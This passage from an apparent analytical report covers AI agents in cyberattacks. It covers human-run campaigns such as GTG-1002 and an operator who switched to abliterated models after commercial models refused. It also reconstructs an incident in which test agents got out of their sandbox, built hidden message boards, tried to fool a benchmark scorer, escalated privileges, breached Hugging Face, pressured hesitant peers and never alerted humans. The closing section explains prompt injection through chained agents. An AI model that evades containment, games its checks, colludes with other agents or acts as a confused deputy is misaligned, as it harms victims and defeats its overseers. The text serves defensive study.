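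Operators with weaker models have more to gain from using teams of agents. At equal cost, teams built on a small open model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare them. Most of the study's tasks did not involve hacking, and each came with an automatic scorer that an intruder would not have. But the NCSC already sees attackers using cheap open models, and a developer's safeguards on its best model do not stop someone from running ten copies of a weaker one.

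## Teams of AI agents run by human attackers

Criminals and spies have used teams of AI agents against real organisations since at least September 2025. In the documented campaigns, people set the goal and built or configured the team. The agents then did most of the work, nearly always using techniques that defenders already knew. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products or AI models. Several of these companies recovered the attackers' own files, which are better evidence than the companies' headlines.

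### GTG-1002 and its approval points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of such a campaign. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

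GTG-1002 used a directed team of agents, with a framework that had Claude divide each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or testing a password, and assign them to Claude sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, much like the harmless halves of the tasks in Jones and colleagues' experiment, and the operators falsely described the whole project as defensive testing. The framework kept written notes on services, credentials and progress so that an attack could resume after an interruption. The group apparently handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

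People still made the main decisions. An operator specified the target, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and, once it had approval, exploring the network. The operator's work took 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result.

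Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this mainly on the request rate, which at times reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. Claude also took in far more text than it wrote, which fits a program sifting stolen data better than a chatbot advising a hacker.

This is good evidence that software ran most of the steps, but it does not show who made the decisions. In the two examples, the operator's work took only about 3 to 5 percent of the total time (assuming the short reviews went with the short tasks), yet the attack could not proceed without it. Of the four decisions used earlier to measure autonomy, the agents made only one, the choice of method. People chose the goal and the target, and could stop the attack at each approval point.

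The operators also had to check the agents' work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The approval points kept the group in control and also gave a person a chance to notice when credentials did not work.

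### Google's two cases

The September 2026 edition of the Google threat intelligence group's quarterly report on attackers' use of AI describes a suspected criminal who broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to steal credentials from other organisations. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports that the attacker built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and some playbooks. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials and fixed their own errors without an operator. They compromised thousands of the other organisations' credentials in under six hours.

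CyberInsider reports that the six hours cover both building the operation and launching it. But the attacker had prepared the playbooks beforehand, which accounts for some of the speed. Google's researchers saw nothing new in the techniques but thought the case was significant because the agents carried them out so quickly and independently. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told The Hacker News that he expects criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to" (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

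Google found an agent platform called "Recon" on a separate server that the server's owner had left exposed. The platform's dashboard could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, which would be hard to use in such numbers without sorting.

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November by Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes the second case, exploit_agent. Google found the system on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data. Several agents, using both frontier and locally hosted models, continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix, because the changes give clues to the flaw being repaired. The system worked out the likely flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. Any site that had not yet installed the fix was a possible victim.

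Google believes attackers may find n-days a more efficient use of language models than zero-days, because a fix gives the model a limited amount of code to study (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Defenders can also have little time to apply a fix. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers. Security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Three days later, a campaign that probably used models to write its exploits began hitting hundreds of organisations.

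Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first attack with no human in the loop at any stage. People were still involved before the attack, since somebody built the system and its configuration file includes a note on where the user should enter the keys for the AI models.

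The server also held data from victims, and the operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The data are good evidence of real break-ins but weaker evidence that the automatic system carried out all of them, because the same server held separate scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers.

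In September, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used on real targets, and Riley presents exploit_agent as the case that changed this. CyberInsider reports the September statement more narrowly, saying that Google had seen no pipelines that both discover and exploit zero-days. Exploit_agent does not contradict that narrower statement, because it starts from flaws that the vendor has already found.

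### Too many agents and too little supervision

Removing people from an attack has drawbacks for the attacker. The clearest evidence is in *BOSSAI*, an investigation published by the security company Acronis in November 2026. A single operator, apparently based in Taiwan, ran a team of 12 AI agents with overlapping roles. Some agents built and maintained the infrastructure, while others scanned for flaws and attacked. The operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, and the theft of medical and personal data.

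Acronis could examine the operator's whole set-up, including its failures. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them. Chinese open models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. The operator had to fall back on running "abliterated" models, altered so that they no longer refuse, on local hardware. These models were less effective, were short of computing power and made many mistakes. They also produced more output than one person could easily handle.

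The operator had also told the agents not to ask questions. The agents then made choices the operator might well have overruled, such as skipping a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. A few minutes of human review, like that in the GTG-1002 campaign, would probably have caught this.

Acronis's technical findings support the conclusion that one person could attack hundreds of organisations at once and get into some of them, while spending much of the time struggling with the agents. Acronis draws a stronger conclusion than its findings support, that the case demonstrates how effective one operator with a system of agents can be.

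Another campaign used far more agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three attackers' servers that TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, found exposed and examined. One attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing tool, to divide the work among 44 agents. Its workflow ran from reconnaissance through exploitation to data theft and a written report. The attacker used it against at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, during a short period in October 2026.

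TrendAI found a report on each organisation, all in the same format and with an index of evidence, so it attributes the work to the platform and not to a person keeping notes. It describes what happened to the 19 organisations as "validation activity", which probably means checking whether suspected weaknesses were real. The phrase does not establish that the attackers broke into all 19.

On one of the other two servers, a human attacker used a language model to speed up planning and writing tools. That campaign lasted 24 days and ended in the theft of land and business records, Windows credentials and email data. On the other, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. The clearest theft of the three cases therefore came from an attack that a person led. Three cases are too few to rank the methods, but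 the number of agents looks like a poor measure of an attack's harm. It may mostly reflect how finely the tool's designer divided up the roles.

### The intrusion in Taiwan

From 1 to 4 July 2026, AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* reports that the government began sending alerts around 20 July. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Israeli security firm Dream made the campaign public in August without naming the country, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack a day later.

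Dream found the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files whose contents are summarised in SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). The attackers built their framework on two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw. It ran up to eight sub-agents at a time, each with its own target or technique. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

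The framework estimated how likely each possible attack chain was to succeed and used the estimates to decide what to try next. For its most successful chain, it predicted a 99 percent chance that the stolen accounts would give access to other internal systems, and 84 of the 85 did. This prediction was easier than it sounds because all the accounts went through the same sign-on system, so once a few had worked, the rest were very likely to work too.

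The framework also checked its own findings repeatedly and discarded seven as false. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people had to do that checking. The archive is a better record of the errors the system caught than of any it missed, so the seven discarded findings do not show how reliable the rest were.

Accounts differ on how much people were involved in the attack. SecureWorld describes minimal human steering. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry described a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents. Dream worked from the attackers' files, whereas the ministry investigated from the victims' side, so each may have seen activity the other missed. Because the ministry has no security product to sell, its account deserves at least as much weight as Dream's.

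Some press coverage also went beyond the evidence. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* mentions eight AI models, but eight was the maximum number of sub-agents running at once. It also says the attack went on to "hit" the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. In SecureWorld's more detailed account, the agents scanned those organisations for weaknesses, which does not mean they broke in.

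### Known techniques, run faster

The campaigns used very few new techniques. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, and most of its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. In Taiwan, the agents got in through weak passwords, exposed test interfaces and faulty login checks. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck points out in TechRadar that the framework did search for unknown flaws, but only in sample code, and that none of its findings led to a confirmed exploit on the live systems. TrendAI likewise describes the attackers' work as "looking for unlocked doors".

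Dekel and Fakterman (2026) survey campaigns tracked by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. They too found attackers whose agents used standard tools to automate intrusions across several platforms and left distinct traces. Exploit_agent is a partial exception because it wrote new exploits, though for flaws that vendors had already patched.

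Attackers can also download ready-made teams of agents. Google saw one attacker use CAIRN, an open-source multi-agent framework, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. It saw another attacker scan organisations in Asia with a platform built on PentAGI, a similar framework. By the end of October, such tools were common enough for Google and Mandiant to publish separate guidance on them, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). The guidance is named after ARTEX, a framework that attackers had used in Japan and South Korea.

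The agents mainly add speed. Unit 42 investigated a breach in which attackers ran several agents in parallel and used structured notes to pass information between sessions. The attackers stole secret keys and tried to take over the victim's software-building systems and AI services. CraftedSignal (2026) reports that the campaign took under 10 hours and that a human team would typically have needed about two weeks. That makes the agents about eight times as fast if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, or more than 30 times as fast in calendar time. The two weeks are an estimate, since nobody timed a human team on the same network. Unit 42 notes that agents shorten the time between the steps of an attack, so defenders have less time to react after each one.

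Most attempts still appear to fail. In an earlier case, Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets that an attacker had tried to exploit, partly with agents and partly by hand, but could confirm only three successes, according to IT Brew. The true number may be higher, because investigators do not see every break-in. Even three successes in 460 attempts can be profitable if attempts are cheap. At a hypothetical $10 per attempt, the attacker would break even if successful break-ins brought in an average of about $1,530.

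### The dispute over the "first" autonomous attack

At least three of these campaigns have a claim to be the first of their kind.

| Campaign | Made public | Claimed to be the first | What limits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | November 2025 | Documented large-scale attack carried out largely without human intervention | People approved each major escalation |
| Taiwan | August 2026 | Known fully autonomous attack on a government | The ministry describes a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents |
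| exploit_agent | November 2026 | Attack with no human in the loop at any stage | People built and configured the system, and it starts from flaws the vendor has fixed |

The claims can all be true because they use different standards. Anthropic measured the share of the work that AI did. The claim about Taiwan is about how little people steered the campaign while it ran, and Google's claim is about whether anyone had to approve an exploit before the system used it. A claim to be first also covers only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd called the Taiwan case "the first one we've heard about".

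Attackers had used AI agents against governments before the attack on Taiwan. GTG-1002 got into government agencies in 2025. According to Trend Micro, another group compromised six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with an AI agent supporting it from initial access to lateral movement. The attack on Taiwan can therefore be the first of its kind only if it was fully autonomous and the earlier ones were not, and the ministry's description makes it doubtful that the attack was fully autonomous.

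Sceptics can make a fairly strong case that "autonomous attack" is mostly a new label. People picked the goals, the agents invented almost nothing, and ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the intrusions. Hogue-Spears objects that Dream's report does not identify the model that ran the attack or publish technical traces that other organisations could search for on their own networks. Its summary also says the attackers installed backdoors (hidden ways back in), but its detailed account says a login check blocked the webshell.

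The usual reply is about economics. Ford argues that the cost of running a capable intrusion has collapsed while the cost of defending an organisation has not changed. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, another security company, expects that attackers will no longer need highly skilled people. Haber probably goes too far, given how much trouble BOSSAI's operator had with unrestricted models. But the economic argument doesn't depend on new techniques. A hospital that hasn't fixed a known flaw is in more danger if agents can try that flaw on thousands of organisations in a day.

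The sceptics are right about novelty, but they are much less convincing if they infer that little has changed. The most important change between GTG-1002 and exploit_agent concerns human approval. In 2025 a person approved each exploit before the agents used it, but in 2026 at least one group had a system that did not wait for approval.

### What the attackers' files can prove

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Acronis, Dream, Google, Trend Micro and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and the sceptics and their critics mostly work for security companies too. Anthropic sells the model that GTG-1002 used, and ends its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. These interests are a reason to discount phrases such as "significant threshold" and "fundamental change", but a much weaker reason to doubt specific observations, such as that a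 server held certain files or that an account sent several requests a second.

The files record what the agents reported, and agents sometimes report successes that never happened. Dream's figures for Taiwan would be hard to rely on if they came only from the framework's own notes. The ministry's confirmation that the attack took place supports Dream's account, though it does not verify every figure.

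The documented campaigns are also a skewed sample. Investigators learned about exploit_agent, BOSSAI, CyberStrikeAI and Recon because the operators left their own servers exposed, and about GTG-1002 because the developer of the model it used was monitoring for misuse. An operator who ran a local model on a secured server would not be discovered in either way. The documented cases may therefore make attackers look clumsier than they are. They may also make attackers' use of agents look more common than it is, because a security company has more reason to publish a case involving 44 AI agents than one in which a patient attacker used a stolen password.

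## How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face or to work together. The break-in is the best-documented attack by a group of agents without human direction, because three parties have reconstructed it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and OpenAI published a technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents wrote to one another and in their reasoning.

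OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a vulnerability and has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would reflect what the models could do.

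### Notes in a software store

Each agent worked in its own sandbox. OpenAI meant to keep most agents apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, its internal store of software packages. The agents shared one set of credentials, which let them both read and write files in the store.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. Agents were now using the store as a message board, and none had needed to exploit a flaw up to this point. By 26 May, partly with information from the board, agents had found a vulnerability that let them use the store as a relay to the internet.

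On 26 June, agents used another previously unknown vulnerability to make themselves administrators of the store. They ran their own commands on it for about a week, until their activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the route to administrator access. The rebuild also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were again using the store to reach the internet. That afternoon they started a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Erasing the old board had not removed the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the old board, and later found that this training had in rare cases reinforced communication through improvised channels.

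### The route into Hugging Face

On 9 July, agents found an application that required no login, run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. They took over the customer's workspace and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14, while METR mentions two.

These credentials gave the agents only the permissions of ordinary users, who can upload datasets. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. The processing system returned some of its own files, including credentials for the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. About eleven and a half hours later, an agent used a second flaw to run a command there. Less than 13 hours after that first foothold, the agents had administrator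 access across several groups of servers.

The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the units that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for databases, cloud accounts and Hugging Face's internal messaging. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this figure covers customer content, not the full reach of the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

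The recovered actions span about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 44 percent of the actions took place on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

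At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but does not know. The remaining agents continued the attack, as one would expect of a self-organising group that keeps shared notes. They got into Hugging Face's private network late that evening and downloaded the source code early on 13 July, before Hugging Face shut them out later that day.

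### A cheat that already worked

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 percent were among those 198. Some of the 198 were impossible because the specified vulnerability could not lead to the flag. Agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task. They had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could calculate the right one. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check whether an agent had obtained its flag through the intended vulnerability. They spent the following days looking for a way to make it look as if they had.

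OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test solutions, but METR concluded that most were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 percent were mainly looking for such clues, while about 30 percent were mainly after solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR had better evidence on this point because it had the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. However, it used an AI model to sort the motives and did not check the results closely, and many agents gave both reasons.

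A risk assessor at Hugging Face would have had difficulty predicting either motive. Rating schemes such as OWASP's rate motive by the reward an attacker stands to gain, and these agents had no use for money or Hugging Face's business secrets. They attacked the company because it might have held files about their test.

### Leaders, rules and sacrifices

By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The first agent to post asked for ideas about an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted.

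The agents had different tasks, but many faced the same obstacle. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, and finding one became a shared goal. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer began giving jobs to other agents, which often passed parts of those jobs on. While it was active, the newcomer sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

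The attack on Hugging Face began as a side branch of this effort. After the first malicious dataset worked, a second agent reproduced the result and posted instructions. A third set up a place on the board for work on Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents switched to that work within hours. They split into what they called lanes, and new coordinators emerged, including the agent that had first run a command on Hugging Face's systems.

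The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a file or a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent found that a shared file had disappeared and its owner was not responding. It looked up what other agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file only when nobody objected. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, although one of them acted on a signature without checking it.

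The system often broke down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* cites an assessment that the agents repeated actions, returned to finished tasks and often failed to hide what they were doing. Some of that waste is to be expected when hundreds of agents look for work on a board that nobody manages.

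Agents also took risks that could only help others. Some experiments were likely to crash the agent that ran them or make it fail its task, so coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to give it up but agreed after others urged it to go ahead, reasoning that its own chances of success might already be close to zero. METR found that agents rarely traded favours, and it found none that relied on others' work without contributing.

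Training is the most likely explanation for the agents' cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that the habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. The earlier calculation, in which ten agents share every success, assumes that they are willing to share. These agents were willing, even though they had separate tasks and OpenAI had not asked them to share.

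### Agents that refused and agents that gave in

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined, some perhaps only briefly. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

METR describes one agent that refused outright. It noticed that another agent was probably responsible for a set of malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. A second agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. Some of the agents that never joined may have been busy with other work or may have stopped running, so their share can't be read as the share that refused.

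The veto rule prevented one harmful act. An agent had found email credentials in the hijacked Modal workspace and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked for consent on the board, but another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto appears to be the one that had posted the exposed credentials and built the first malicious dataset, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers.

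Other agents gave in to pressure. One was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another into unintended behaviour. It resembles prompt injection, because the agents treated messages from unknown senders on an unprotected board as authoritative. But here the senders were mostly copies of the same model, and no outsider was directing them.

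No agent warned a human. METR searched all its records and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. They reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read all of this, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

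The investigators list several doubts about the result. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying, which may have made the attackers' reasoning look more innocent and their teamwork more impressive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack it was analyzing. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected them.

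The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer.

These doubts affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents is reliable because it comes mainly from a simple text search for agents that had used the board. METR also picked 100 messages at random and identified the likely author of 99 in its records. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it relies on an AI classifier to identify which agents took part. The descriptions of motives and teamwork are the least certain because they depend on the analysis agents' judgement and on which episodes those agents selected for the investigators.

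Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the period that METR could examine. METR's report therefore contains little about how the behaviour arose in May and June or how well OpenAI responded, and OpenAI is the main source on both.

### Four warnings

By its own account, OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

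| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
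| 4–5 July | The store crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the store's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

The last warning came six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that warning, and in the meantime agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

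OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response in July. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and the company failed to act on that information. One reason it gives is that such behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. In early July, its staff treated the break-in as a software flaw. They fixed that flaw, but the agents still tended to look for others. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had solved the problem.

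OpenAI now uses AI systems to check its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says these systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may well be true, though OpenAI refined its search for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. An alert alone would not have been enough, since the right people received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

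### The tests with normal safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also tested a separate system that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recorded run tested.

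These results make a repeat by ordinary customers' agents much less likely but don't rule it out. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, which might have been enough, because the attack spread from the discoveries of a few agents. The review of recorded runs also can't show what the agents would have done after the system blocked their first attempt, and these agents were unusually persistent. OpenAI could not have run the test with every safeguard on, because its filters against hacking would have blocked it.

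### New threat agent or failed containment

Many security specialists see the incident mainly as a failure of containment. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* argues that developers must prove their test environments can contain the capabilities they deliberately expose. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques mundane and advises readers to treat an AI company's talk of dangerously powerful models as marketing until somebody corroborates it. The security company Elastic says its existing detection rules cover the kinds of behaviour involved, though it also has a commercial interest in saying so. Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, an early internet worm that also began as an experiment and escaped.

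OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials with permission to write to the store. Somebody had left Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and a Modal customer had left an application without a login. If OpenAI had completely isolated its sandboxes, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face.

But not all of the weaknesses were ordinary, since the agents found several zero-days, both in the store's software and at Hugging Face. Willison points out that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. SANS also supports its case with benchmark results in which the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 percent of exploitation tasks. But OpenAI later reported that 700 ExploitGym tasks, or 78 percent, had been solved by at least one of its models, though that count includes the best of many attempts. The suspicion that the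 story was marketing is also much weaker now that the victim and outside investigators have confirmed the main events.

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case in which a collective of AI agents attacked without authorisation. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI overstates the case when it says that the agents defeated hardened production environments, given the exposed credentials and the changes Hugging Face has since made. Its claim that the agents acted as a collective is much better supported, since one agent found the credentials, another ran the first command, and others took over when the coordinators stopped. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have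 reached.

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, and better containment is the right remedy for a company that tests such models. But poor containment does not explain why hundreds of agents with separate tasks joined an attack that nobody had ordered. Hugging Face also could not have applied that remedy, because it had no control over OpenAI's sandboxes. A company in that position does best to treat the collective as a threat agent in its own right, because an assessor who rated each agent separately would miss the persuasion and shared discoveries that made the attack possible.

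### Collectives in the hands of human attackers

OpenAI expects criminals and states to adopt the same method, and considers this a credible near-term threat. Michael Dalton of OpenAI made the same prediction at the Black Hat security conference in August. OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, moves one step at a time, or is limited by how much a human team can keep track of.

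In some ways, a deliberate attacker would have an easier job. The test agents spent most of their effort on a scorer that did not work as they thought, and attacked Hugging Face in the vague hope of finding clues. An attacker could give every agent the same goal from the start and provide a proper message board, which would remove much of the duplicated work. The agents would also not need to persuade one another to attack, because their instructions would already call for it.

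Computing power is the main obstacle to criminal groups mounting a similar attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets for several days of work. It has not published what they cost, but most criminal groups could not afford even what METR spent to analyse the records. A smaller group of agents would make fewer discoveries, and one running on a weaker model might not find the zero-days at all. It could still use n-days and exposed passwords, which were enough for much smaller teams of human attackers in many earlier intrusions.

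## Attacks that pass through the victim's own AI agents

An attacker who cannot afford a team of AI agents may be able to use the victim's. Organisations increasingly run agents that read email, query databases and send messages, and these agents already hold credentials that an intruder would otherwise have to steal. The attacker supplies text that leads the victim's agents to carry out the steps of the attack. The attacker is still the threat agent, and the AI agents are intermediaries.

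### The confused deputy

The underlying weakness is older than AI agents. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) on a shared commercial machine. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the customers' billing records were also stored. A user without permission to change those records gave their file name as the destination for the compiler's output. The compiler overwrote them, because the operating system checked only the compiler's permission to write to the file, not the user's. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that has legitimate rights and is led to use them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

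*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) applies Hardy's idea of the confused deputy to systems of AI agents. An AI agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, because the compiler's user could abuse only the file name, whereas an agent may treat any text it reads as a request. Prompt injection can therefore turn any agent into a confused deputy if it reads text from strangers and has rights they lack.

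When agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's prompt. The receiving agent has to act on some of that output. A database agent, for example, would be useless if it ignored every request from other agents. But the receiving agent usually cannot tell whether a request began with an employee or with a line in an email that another agent had read. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4 percent of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and 100 percent to attacks that exploited their trust in another agent. Those percentages would fit a test of 18 agents, with a difference of only one agent between the two results. The tests are therefore good evidence that agents trust each other too readily, but weaker evidence that they trust each other more than other sources.

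### One email and three agents

Suppose our hospital divides its office work among three agents. A mail assistant reads incoming messages but cannot open patient records. A records agent can query the patient database but cannot contact anyone outside. A dispatch agent sends letters and emails but cannot query the database. An outsider then emails the hospital a message with hidden instructions to send out the patient list.

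| Agent | What it does | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | Reads the email and asks the records agent for the patient list | Treats a stranger's text as an instruction from the hospital |
| Records agent | Runs the query and passes on the list | Assumes that an employee is behind the mail assistant's request |
| Dispatch agent | Sends the list to the address in the email | Assumes that somebody has approved the contents and the recipient |

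Each agent stayed within its permissions, and none could have leaked the list alone. The hospital gave each agent sensible permissions but did not consider what the three could do together.

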